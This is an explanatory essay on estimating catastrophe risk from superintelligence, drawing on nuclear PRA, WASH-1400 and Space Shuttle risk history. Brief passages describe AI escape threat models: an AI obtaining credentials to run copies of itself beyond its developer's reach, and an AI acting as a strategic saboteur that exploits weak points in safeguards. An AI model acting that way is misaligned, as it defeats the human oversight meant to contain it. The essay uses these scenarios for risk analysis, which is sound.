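# Estimating the probability of catastrophe for an AI system that has never been deployed

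## What would a probability of AI catastrophe mean, and who needs one?

A probability of AI catastrophe is how likely an AI system is to cause a specified kind of disaster. The debate mostly concerns superintelligence, an AI system that outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks, and the disaster at issue is human extinction or the permanent loss of human control over AI. Nobody has deployed a superintelligence, so nobody can count how often one fails. Nuclear and aerospace engineers have faced a milder form of this problem for decades, and have developed methods for estimating the chance of accidents that had never happened, sometimes in machines that had never run.

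Estimating the probability of catastrophe became a practical problem when campaigners and legislators began to propose bans on superintelligence. Unless a ban is permanent, it needs a test for when to lift it, and one obvious test is whether the probability of catastrophe is low enough.

### What would end a ban

The best-known proposal is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published in October 2025. Tens of thousands of people have signed it. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is both strong public buy-in and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". The full wording is in the institute's announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*.

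Pollsters can measure public buy-in. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Zvi Mowshowitz cited the organisers' own polling, in which 64% agreed with the statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. Scientific consensus on safety is harder to pin down, because safety comes in degrees. One scientist might call a system safe because they put its chance of causing extinction at 1 in a million, while another might use the same word for a chance of 1 in 200, which is 5,000 times higher.

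In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The act would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause other advanced AI development, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, Sanders and Casar would end the pause only once a new federal regulator is up and running, with clear rules and a process for reviewing models. They give no condition for ending the ban, and no probability for either measure. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reported that the pause would cover systems whose training took 10^25 or more computing operations. The amount of computing used to train a system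 is at best a rough proxy for its danger.

A later Congress could repeal even a "permanent" ban. If the bill became law, Congress would therefore be the ban-lifting body, meaning the authority that can decide to end the ban. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave the bill long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress, so the question may never arise.

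Bernie Sanders's proposed superintelligence ban shows what happens when a legal test depends on whether something is possible but not on how probable it is. The bill would outlaw any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", defined as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has such traits. The sponsors may well want that result. But "could" sets no minimum probability, so a regulator can't use the definition to distinguish a trait that makes superintelligence likely from one that makes it barely conceivable.

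The British counterpart reached Parliament in the same month. The campaign group ControlAI drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law (Pinsent Masons, *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). The government will not back it (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* contains no clause for ending its prohibition on superintelligence, and it uses graded terms rather than a probability. Developers commit an offence if they recklessly disregard a "substantial risk" that their work could produce a superintelligence. The Home Secretary may suspend an activity that breaches the rules and carries a "material risk" of contributing to one. Before prescribing precautions for developers, the Home Secretary must explain to Parliament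 why those precautions give a "reasonable degree of assurance". All of these phrases concern the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence. The draft has no test for whether a finished superintelligence would be safe, because it does not permit anyone to build one.

A body deciding whether to lift a ban would have a risk threshold whether or not it wrote one down. If it would refuse permission at a 1-in-10 chance of extinction and grant it at 1 in a billion, its limit is somewhere in between, and other people can argue with that limit only if the body states it. Nuclear regulators already publish such limits as numerical safety targets. The law often does without numbers, since juries convict when they find guilt "beyond reasonable doubt" and judges do not usually translate the phrase into a percentage. But juries draw on centuries of practice and appeal courts can correct them, while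 this body would be deciding its first case, possibly with no chance to correct a mistake.

### Three questions about risk

Engineers commonly take their definition of risk from Stanley Kaplan and B. John Garrick, two American risk analysts who published *On the Quantitative Definition of Risk* in 1981. Kaplan and Garrick treated risk as the answer to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does go wrong, what are the consequences? An analyst lists scenarios (s), and gives each one a likelihood (p) and an amount of damage (x). The risk is the whole list:

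R = {⟨s₁, p₁, x₁⟩, ⟨s₂, p₂, x₂⟩, ⟨s₃, p₃, x₃⟩, …}

One scenario might be that an AI system obtains the credentials to run copies of itself outside its developer's computers and nobody manages to shut the copies down. If the scenarios do not overlap, the overall probability of catastrophe is the sum of the probabilities of all the catastrophic ones. The total will be too low if the analyst fails to think of one of them.

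Kaplan and Garrick disliked the common shorthand that risk is probability times consequence, for a reason that matters a good deal for extinction. A 1-in-10,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive gives the same product as the certain death of 800,000. Society could investigate the loss of 800,000 people and change its rules, but no society would remain after extinction. A body deciding whether to lift a ban could not distinguish the two cases if it received only the product.

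ControlAI's draft would require the Home Secretary to set out threat models, including the pathways by which developers' work could go wrong, and to explain how each precaution should reduce the risk. It would not require anyone to estimate how likely a pathway is, with or without the precaution.

### Frequency and degree of belief

The p in Kaplan and Garrick's list can stand for either a frequency or a degree of belief. A frequency is the share of trials in which an event happens, over a long run of similar trials. If a make of pump fails to start 3 times in 1,000 attempts, its failure frequency is about 0.003 per attempt. A degree of belief is how confident a person is in a claim, given their evidence. The philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti developed this idea in the 1920s and 1930s and tied it to betting. In their account, someone who believes a claim to degree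 0.003 would regard 3 pence as a fair price for a ticket that pays £10 if the claim is true.

Engineers draw a related distinction between aleatory uncertainty, which comes from chance variation, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. Because of aleatory uncertainty, even an engineer who knew the pump's failure rate exactly could not say whether it will start tomorrow. An engineer who has watched only 20 starts also faces epistemic uncertainty, because she cannot tell whether the failure rate is 0.003 or 0.03, and more data would help. Since the two often occur together, Kaplan and Garrick used the term "probability of frequency". For instance, an analyst might have a 90% degree of belief that the pump's failure frequency is below 0.01.

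The first deployment of a superintelligence can happen only once, so it has no frequency, and any probability assigned to it can only be a degree of belief. The philosopher Karl Popper held that a single event can also have an objective probability, a "propensity" that lies in the physical set-up. Even if he was right, assessors would have no repeated trials from which to measure the propensity, and the figure they gave the ban-lifting body would still be their degree of belief about it. Much of their uncertainty would also be epistemic, because the system may already exist by the time of the decision, and whether it would turn on its operators if it had the chance may be largely a fact about how it works that the assessors do not know.

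Degrees of belief can still be better or worse, and in most fields people can check them. If a meteorologist gives a 30% chance of rain on hundreds of days, anyone can look up whether it rained on about 30% of them. A common measure for single forecasts is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better.

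Suppose two forecasters assess the same deployment, and one puts the chance of extinction at 10% while the other puts it at 0.01%. If humanity survives, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.00000001, so the lower forecast scores better. If humanity dies out, the lower forecast scores worse, at 0.9998 against 0.81, but nobody is alive to calculate the scores. Any comparison people can make afterwards will therefore favour the lower forecast, whichever forecaster reasoned better. Survival is also weak evidence for that forecast. The forecasters gave survival a 90% and a 99.99% chance, so it should shift a neutral observer's odds between them by a factor of only about 1.11. If the catastrophe were a permanent loss of control instead of extinction, people might live to record the forecasting error, but they could no longer do much about it.

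### The event, the unit and the conditions

A figure such as "1 in 10,000" is meaningless unless its author specifies the event. Supporters of the same bill have quite different events in mind. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported that Sanders spoke of a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who backs the bill in a personal capacity, told its sponsors in a statement quoted by Cappelletti that on the current path the "most likely outcome is an existential catastrophe for humanity". A probability that includes Chernobyl-scale accidents will be higher than one for extinction alone, perhaps by a very large factor. Scholz gives an event and a condition ("the current path") but no time limit, and "most likely" could mean 90% or only that this outcome is more probable than any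 other.

The system needs a definition too. Sanders and Casar's bill includes any AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The 2025 statement's introductory text, which thezvi reproduced, describes systems that significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. An estimate for a system that only just meets the bill's definition would be of little use for one that meets the statement's.

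Then there is the unit. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000 per year, that it stays the same every year, and that one year's luck has no bearing on the next. The chance of getting through a single year is 0.9999. The chance of getting through 50 years is 0.9999 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 0.995. What remains is the chance of at least one catastrophe:

1 − 0.9999^50 ≈ 0.005, or about 0.5%

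That is 1 in 200. The same "1 in 10,000" gives very different totals depending on whether it applies to each system or to each release of a new model. The numbers of systems and releases below are illustrative.

| "1 in 10,000" applies to | Exposure over 50 years | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| each year | 50 years | 0.5% |
| each system, each year | 10 systems, so 500 system-years | 4.9% |
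| each deployment | 20 releases a year, so 1,000 deployments | 9.5% |

These sums treat the risks from each year and each system as independent, which suits aleatory uncertainty. Under epistemic uncertainty, those risks can be linked. Suppose a design has a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw that would certainly cause a catastrophe within a year, and is otherwise harmless. The risk in the first year is 1 in 10,000, as before. But the risk over 50 years is also 1 in 10,000, one-fiftieth of the earlier figure, because a design that survives its first year cannot have the flaw. Running ten copies doesn't increase the risk either, since all of them have the flaw or none does. So before anyone multiplies an annual figure for an AI system, they need to know how much of it reflects chance and how much reflects ignorance about the design.

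The conditions placed on a probability can change it just as much. A forecaster might give a 10% chance that superintelligence causes human extinction by 2100, and only a 50% chance that anyone builds one by then. The chance of extinction if one is built is then 20%. A body deciding whether to lift a ban needs a narrower conditional probability, the chance of catastrophe if it permits a particular system with particular safeguards for particular uses. It would also want an estimate of the risk if it refuses, because a project in another country might go ahead anyway. According to Roll Call, Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry resist a mandatory pause in one country without an international agreement.

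### A system without an operating history

For most machines, the estimate is ultimately based on operating history, the record of how the system or equivalent systems have performed in real use. A motor insurer, for example, can use the claims of millions of drivers. A system has no operating history if it has never been in real use and no earlier system resembles it closely enough to stand in for it. Tests do not automatically fill this gap, because they reflect what their designers expect real use to be like.

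Earlier technologies have also started, as superintelligence would, with no operating record. The first nuclear power stations had no predecessors whose accidents anyone could count. In April 1981 NASA sent two astronauts up on the space shuttle's first orbital flight, with no uncrewed orbital flight beforehand. A new flight-control program also starts with zero hours in service, and even a small revision can make it behave differently from the version that has flown. But the engineers who built reactors and spacecraft had a considerable advantage, because many of the valves, pumps and switches they used had already been in service elsewhere for years. They could look up how often each part failed and use that to try to estimate how often the whole machine would fail.

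## How do nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown that has never happened?

Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate the chance of a meltdown from the failure rates of a reactor's parts. They work out which combinations of failures would damage the core. Paté-Cornell noted in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (2025) that, for the first nuclear power stations, analysts could draw on experience with similar parts in the US Navy's early submarine reactors.

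The first full-scale PRA of nuclear power was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called by its report number, WASH-1400. When it came out, American commercial reactors of the type it covered had run for about 200 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year) without melting any fuel. WASH-1400 nonetheless put the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year.

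### How the method works

A reactor core can melt even after the reactor has shut down, because radioactive fragments in the fuel keep producing heat as they decay. Stopping the chain reaction cuts the heat to a few per cent of its normal level, but that is still enough to melt the fuel eventually if nothing carries it away. A reactor probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is therefore largely a study of how cooling could fail.

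The analyst starts by listing initiating events, the faults that could set off an accident, such as a broken cooling pipe or a power cut that forces the reactor to shut down. The analyst then assigns each event a frequency, for example once in 30 years.

The analyst draws an event tree for each initiating event. The tree runs forward in time and splits at every safeguard, with one branch for the safeguard working and one for it failing. After a pipe break, for example, the emergency cooling pumps may or may not start. Each path through the tree is a possible accident that ends with the core either safe or damaged.

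To find the probability of each branch on which a safeguard fails, the analyst draws a fault tree, which works backwards from the failure to its possible causes and joins them with logic gates. *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) gives the example of two open valves side by side on a water line. The water stops only if both valves close, so an AND gate joins the two failures. If the valves sat one behind the other, either could block the flow, so an OR gate would join them.

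The analyst multiplies the probabilities at an AND gate, provided the failures are independent, and adds them at an OR gate. Adding slightly overestimates the chance of failure, but the result is close enough when the probabilities are small. If each valve wrongly closes 1 time in 1,000, the side-by-side arrangement fails about 1 time in a million and the single pipe about 1 time in 500.

The trees give the analyst a list of minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that would cause the accident, but would not if any one of them were missing. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a set of NASA training slides by Siriwardana, lists the cut sets for a small fluid system. The system fails if the pump fails (a probability of 10 in a million), if either of two check valves fails (1 in a million each), or if the tank fails (0.1 in a million). The remaining valves have backups,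 so two of them must fail together, which can happen in four ways (1 in a million each). The total is 16.1 in a million, and the pump accounts for over 60% of it, so a designer who wanted a safer system would start with the pump.

A real reactor has too many possible accident paths to list, perhaps billions according to Lewis and colleagues, so analysts have to discard most of them as too improbable to matter.

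The trees also include human errors, such as an operator misreading a gauge or a technician leaving a valve shut after maintenance. WASH-1400 assigned probabilities to these errors, but Lewis and colleagues found the data weak, with much of it coming from other industries or expert opinion. They also suspected that WASH-1400 gave too little weight to operators' ability to rescue a plant by improvising.

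### A worked example

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose that a reactor loses its outside electricity supply 0.03 times a year, or about once every 33 years. Two diesel generators stand ready to power the cooling pumps, and each fails 2% of the time. If both fail, the core survives only if somebody restores power before the fuel overheats, and in 10% of cases nobody does. If the generators fail independently, the chance that both fail is 0.02 × 0.02, or 0.0004. The event tree then has three paths:

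| After outside power fails | Calculation | Frequency per year | Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one generator works | 0.03 × 0.9996 | about 0.03 | safe |
| Both fail, but power returns in time | 0.03 × 0.0004 × 0.9 | 10.8 in a million | safe |
| Both fail, and power does not return in time | 0.03 × 0.0004 × 0.1 | 1.2 in a million | damaged |

The analyst repeats this for every other initiating event and adds up the frequencies of all the paths that end in core damage. The total, called the core damage frequency, is the estimated number of such accidents per reactor-year.

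An accident with a frequency of 1.2 in a million per year would happen about once in 830,000 years, so nobody could measure its rate by waiting. But engineers can measure the inputs to the estimate. Grid records show how often the power fails, and a few thousand test starts would give a good idea of how often a generator fails to start.

### Failures that share a cause

Multiplying 2% by 2% is correct only if one generator's failure doesn't make the other's more likely. But two generators at the same plant may well share a design, a fuel supplier and a maintenance crew. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

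Suppose that 5% of each generator's failures come from a cause that disables both. The chance of a shared failure is 5% of 0.02, or 0.001. Each generator's chance of failing on its own falls to 0.019, so the chance that both do so by coincidence is 0.019², or about 0.00036. The frequency of core damage becomes:

0.03 × (0.001 + 0.019²) × 0.10 ≈ 4.1 in a million per year

That is more than three times the earlier figure, although each generator is as reliable as before. The shared cause accounts for almost three-quarters of the risk. If it would also disable a third generator, it limits how much adding one would reduce the risk.

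| Core damage per year from this event | Two generators | Three generators |
|---|---|---|
| All failures independent | 1.2 in a million | 0.024 in a million |
| 5% of failures disable every generator | 4.1 in a million | 3.0 in a million |

If the generators fail independently, the third one makes core damage 50 times rarer, but with the shared cause it reduces the frequency by only about a quarter. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would understate the risk of the three-generator plant by a factor of more than 100.

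Engineers disagreed about how likely the scram system, which shuts a reactor down in an emergency, was to fail. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) reports that General Electric put the odds of failure at less than 1 in 400 trillion. E. P. Epler, a consultant to the government's reactor safety committee, allowed for common causes, which can disable several components at once, and estimated that about 1 scram in 1,000 would fail. Inspectors at the Kahl reactor in West Germany did find such a cause. The plastic coating on all the new relays in its scram circuit had not cured properly, so they shared the same defect and having several of them gave no protection.

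Analysts struggle to measure how many failures share a cause, because such failures are rare. Siriwardana's slides use figures from the nuclear industry for spacecraft, because there have been too few launches to produce spacecraft figures. The WASH-1400 team faced a harder problem in estimating the chance that three neighbouring control rods would all fail. A single rod failed about 1 time in 10,000. If the rods were independent, all three would fail 1 time in a trillion. If 1% of single failures affected every rod, all three would fail 1 time in a million. The team multiplied these two probabilities and took the square root, which gave 1 in a billion. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of this "boggles the mind". An ordinary average of the same two probabilities is about 1 in 2 million, which is 500 times higher than the team's estimate.

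### Carrying the uncertainty through

Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so the analyst gives each one a range. A computer picks a random value from each range, calculates the result, and repeats this several thousand times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final figure is. In Siriwardana's slides, the width of each range depends on where the data came from. Records of the same component on another launch vehicle get an "error factor" of 3, which roughly means the analyst is 90% confident that the true rate lies between a third of the central estimate and three times it. An undocumented guess by a non-expert gets a factor of 15.

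In the generator example, if the share of common-cause failures could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, the frequency of core damage could be between 1.8 and about 13 in a million. The computer varies only the inputs in the model, so this range doesn't account for accidents the analyst never thought of.

### Core damage, release and harm

A damaged core hurts people outside the plant only if radioactive material also escapes from the containment building and wind or water carries it to them. Engineers estimate the three stages separately.

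For the last stage, WASH-1400 calculated the effects of 140,000 combinations of release size, weather and exposed population. It estimated a 1 in 3 million chance per reactor-year of an accident that would kill ten or more people soon afterwards, and a 1 in 100 million chance of one that would kill 1,000 or more. Its estimate for a core melt was 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, so about 1 melt in 150 would kill ten or more people in the short term. These figures leave out later deaths from cancer, which WASH-1400 estimated separately.

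### The Reactor Safety Study and its critics

The US Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, badly needed an estimate of the probability of a severe reactor accident. In 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that such an accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of damage. The commission called it extremely unlikely, but its only evidence was a poll of experts. Opponents of nuclear power quoted the estimated death toll for years.

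By Wellock's account, the commission's attempt to update the study in the mid-1960s went badly. The estimated death toll rose because reactors had become larger. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that a major accident would happen no more than once in 500 years of operation. Another estimate of the chance ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion. The commission did not publish the results and refused to give them to Senator Mike Gravel when he asked, but it agreed to produce a new study. Congress also wanted a basis for deciding whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which dealt with compensation for nuclear accidents.

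In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the work. By then he had better computers, more operating data, and the fault tree, which Bell Labs had developed for the US missile programme. Stephen Hanauer, one of the commission's advisers, still had doubts, asking, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" Sixty people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of about $4 million. They examined two reactors in detail and extended the results to 100.

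The executive summary of the Reactor Safety Study reassured readers that 100 reactors were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite strike on an American city. Critics attacked both the comparison and the calculations behind it. In 1977 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which had taken over as regulator, appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis and colleagues judged the method sound and recommended that the regulator use it more. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were sure that its stated margin of error, a factor of five in either direction, was too narrow. When a television interviewer on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* asked Lewis whether the findings might be right with no way to measure whether they were, he replied, "That's exactly right." The Electric Power Research Institute, the industry's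 research body, had more confidence in the numbers. Its *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study was more likely to have overstated the risk than understated it, and that any understatement was at most a factor of four.

In January 1979 the regulator's chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent Congress a statement withdrawing the commission's endorsement of the executive summary. The commission also no longer regarded the estimate of overall risk as reliable. Its staff could still use PRA to compare designs and rank accidents by importance, but not to calculate absolute failure probabilities without adequate data.

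The ranking had already proved useful. For one type of reactor, a problem with a check valve contributed most to the core-melt estimate, and operators then dealt with it. Rasmussen's team had also found that much of the risk came from small leaks, routine disturbances and human error, while regulators had paid more attention to the sudden rupture of a large pipe. In September 1978 Lewis and colleagues complained that the regulator's research and rules still did not reflect this finding.

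Six months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a routine loss of feedwater shut down a reactor. A relief valve then stuck open, causing a small leak of coolant. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted. Wellock credits WASH-1400 with identifying the weaknesses behind the accident. But a single accident could not confirm the figure of 1 in 20,000, because that would require the records of many reactors over many years.

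### What the method needs

PRA works best on a machine whose parts behave much the same wherever they are installed. Otherwise, an analyst can't use a valve's record in one plant to estimate its reliability in another. Even reactor parts don't fully meet this condition, since a valve that has been reliable in ordinary service may fail in the heat and steam of an accident. The trees also treat each part as either working or failed, though real valves sometimes fail only partly, by leaking.

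Engineers also need failure data for the parts. Where data were missing, Rasmussen's team relied on engineers' judgement. Lewis and colleagues defended this by comparing it to horse racing, where the starting odds are only opinions but closely match the results over many races because the people who set them have so much experience. The team used judgement to estimate the probabilities of individual steps, mostly familiar ones, rather than the probability of a core melt as a whole. The reviewers worried most about failures that nobody had experienced, such as the bursting of the steel pressure vessel that holds a reactor's core.

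An analyst also has to understand the physics of a failure. In March 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many safety systems at once. After five and a half hours the operators lost the use of the last four of their eleven pressure-relief valves. The WASH-1400 team treated the timing as random and calculated a 63% chance that those four would have failed sooner, when the reactor was hotter and the loss more dangerous. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that the valves stopped because their shared supply of compressed air ran out. By the team's reasoning, a car that ran out of petrol after 250 miles would have a 15% chance of going 500 miles on its next tank.

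The list of accidents must also be nearly complete. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts admitted that they could not prove they had thought of everything, but they had a good argument that they had not missed much. Only melting fuel could release a large amount of radioactivity, and they knew which physical processes could melt it, so they could work backwards from melting fuel to the accidents that could cause it. Even so, a reader of the study would not have concluded that fire was an important cause of accidents, despite the fire at Browns Ferry.

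The reviewers disagreed about how much accidents missing from the analysis could raise the risk. Some thought they could raise it by a small multiple at most, while others had a "nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, doubted that anyone could use the method to show with high confidence that reactors were much safer than their operating record already showed. Reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a meltdown, far too short a time to establish a rate of one in 20,000 reactor-years.

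Finally, PRA requires that the causes of failure do not respond to the safeguards. WASH-1400 gives no probability for sabotage, and Lewis and colleagues approved of the omission because nobody could estimate one with any confidence. A saboteur might well choose to attack while one diesel generator is under repair, whereas ordinary equipment failures are not timed that way. A saboteur who knew the plant in the worked example could disable both generators and then cut the power line. The chance of core damage would then depend on the saboteur's skill and intentions, and hardly at all on the generators' 2% failure rates. This is strategic failure, in which a person or system picks out the weak points in the safeguards. An AI system trying to escape human control would be in the saboteur's position, and a superintelligent one might understand the safeguards better than their designers.

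## How accurate have such estimates been for new systems?

Most estimates for new systems have been too low. Where engineers have been able to check, the real risk was often 3 to 10 times what a careful analysis found, or would have found if anyone had done one. Managers who estimated the risk without an analysis have been wrong by a factor of thousands. These systems failed without sabotage, in ways that their assessors had missed or played down.

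NASA calls such dangers unknown and underappreciated risks. An unknown risk is missing from the analyst's list of accidents, while an underappreciated risk is listed but assigned too low a probability.

### The Space Shuttle

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions between 1981 and 2011 and lost two shuttles, each with a crew of seven. Challenger broke up during launch in January 1986, on the 25th flight, and Columbia during re-entry in February 2003. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the first accident. He wrote in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA would expect to lose one shuttle in 300 years of daily launches.

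Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected the more formal estimates in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. The table combines these with Feynman's two.

| Date | Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Before Challenger | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Before Challenger | Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
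| 1982 | A contractor's engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | A second contractor, using more failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar PRA that did not integrate the shuttle's main elements | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full-scope PRAs | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| 2011 | A full-scope PRA applied in hindsight to the first flight | 1 in 12 |

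These figures are not all estimates of the same quantity, because the later ones describe a safer shuttle. The last row is the best guide to the risk the first crew faced. It comes from *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011), which calculated the risk of earlier flights using the PRA model from the end of the programme. That model included the lessons of both accidents.

Newspapers reported a slightly higher risk. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quoted a Florida Today story that put it at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. According to *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011), the story described an internal study that NASA had not yet released in full. *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors* (Orr, 2015) shows that the published version gives 1 in 12 for the first flight and accounts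 for its ejection seats. Only the two-man crews of the first four flights had working ones. The 1 in 9 may be an average over nine flights, most of them without ejection seats, or NASA may have revised its numbers before publication. On either figure, management underestimated the risk by a factor of roughly 10,000.

The flight record alone is enough to reject management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 per flight. At that risk, the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights would have been about 1 in a million. The record doesn't rule out the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, which would have made the chance about 39%. The figure of 1 in 12 was calculated from a model rather than measured.

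By 2009 the PRA agreed well with experience. Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, in *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, calculated a risk of 1 in 85, with a range from 1 in 59 to 1 in 123, and compared it with two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. This agreement is weak evidence of how well PRA predicts, since the analysts already knew how both shuttles had been lost.

### Success as evidence of safety

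NASA officials supported management's figure with an argument rather than failure data. They argued that because the shuttle carried people, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. He preferred the method of the range safety officer, who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of earlier solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for a mature design and that great care might achieve slightly better than 1 in 100. Each shuttle had two solid-fuel boosters, which doubled the risk.

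A booster seal failure destroyed Challenger after years of trouble with the seals. *JSC Safety and Mission Assurance Space Shuttle Program Legacy Report* (Johnson, 2012) lists gas-sealing problems in the boosters on 14 of the 24 earlier flights. On one flight, hot gas had eroded a rubber sealing ring to a depth of a third of its radius. Tests had shown that a ring would fail only if the erosion was a full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode at all. A new bridge has no safety factor if one of its beams cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, even if the bridge is still standing.

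Columbia was a similar case. Insulating foam broke off the external fuel tank and punctured the wing. Benjamin and colleagues class both risks as underappreciated rather than unknown, because engineers had known before the accidents that foam could damage the shuttle and that the seals could fail in the cold. A complete list of hazards would therefore not have saved either crew.

Feynman also made a rough estimate of risks that nobody had identified. The shuttle's main engines had run for about 250,000 seconds in tests and flights, with 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half of that time. Engineers had fixed most of the causes, but Feynman thought it reasonable to expect at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds. A mission used each engine for about 500 seconds, so the chance of a surprise was about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. The manufacturer's engineers had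 put the total risk at 1 in 10,000. Feynman's method works without a list of hazards, but only where people have survived and recorded earlier failures.

He had only praise for the way NASA checked the flight software. An independent group tried to find errors as if it were a hostile customer. Orr, who worked on verifying that software, later reported that it still contained more than 300 errors when Challenger flew, and that engineers kept finding them for 25 years. None caused an accident, and most could not have endangered a crew, but one that had been in the software since before the first flight could have done so in a rare kind of emergency.

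Hamlin found that the shuttle's risk barely improved over the first 25 flights and fell substantially only after accidents, when the main dangers became obvious. To comply with a government directive, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam in the late 1990s. More debris then struck the shuttle, and the total risk rose by about 80%, according to Benjamin and colleagues.

NASA has also overestimated risk. During the Apollo programme, one of its risk assessments put the chance of success at less than 5%, according to Jones (2021), in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis*. The agency's administrator feared that such numbers would do irreparable harm, and ended numerical risk assessment. Apollo then landed astronauts on the Moon in six of its seven attempts and lost nobody in space. Jones attributes this partly to NASA's intense work on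 safety after a fire killed three astronauts on the ground in 1967. If he is right, the estimate may have been reasonable when it was made but too pessimistic after that work. Apollo's success persuaded NASA that it didn't need such estimates, and it designed the shuttle without them.

### The early flights of other rockets

Rockets provide much more data than the shuttle because so many have failed. Benjamin and colleagues examined 19 launch systems that first flew between 1957 and 1998. Among those with at least five launches, 21 of the first 75 flights (28%) failed. About 7% of all 3,665 launches of the 19 systems up to 1999 failed.

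This fourfold gap shows how much danger can remain in a machine that its builders consider ready to launch. It is not a comparison of prediction with outcome, because nobody had done a PRA for most of these rockets. Whenever a rocket failed, engineers looked for the cause and removed it, and the chance of failure typically halved after about 40 flights.

Experience with a similar earlier rocket helped a great deal. The American Delta rocket was developed from Thor, which failed in five of its first ten launches. Delta's designers replaced the parts that had proved unreliable, and most of Thor's hidden faults were gone by Delta's first flight. Atlas, which had no such predecessor, failed ten times in its first 19 flights.

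Analysts can use a rocket's own record in place of a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). NASA required companies to show by PRA that their commercial spacecraft had no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing the crew during ascent. Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, called such a calculation "scant evidence" of the actual risk. They instead used the Falcon 9's 18 successes and one failure, and the typical rate at which rockets improve, to estimate a 6% chance that the next launch would fail. Assuming an escape system would save the crew in 80–90% of failures, they estimated the risk to a crew at between 1 in 81 and 1 in 160.

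The Falcon 9 would have had to reach its 129th flight without another failure before the average estimate met NASA's requirement. The forecast chance of failure on the 40th flight was 5%. The rocket has since flown hundreds of times with very few failures, so that forecast now looks too pessimistic. An estimate that starts from the poor record of earlier rockets can be slow to reflect the better reliability of a new one.

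### Core melts, predicted and observed

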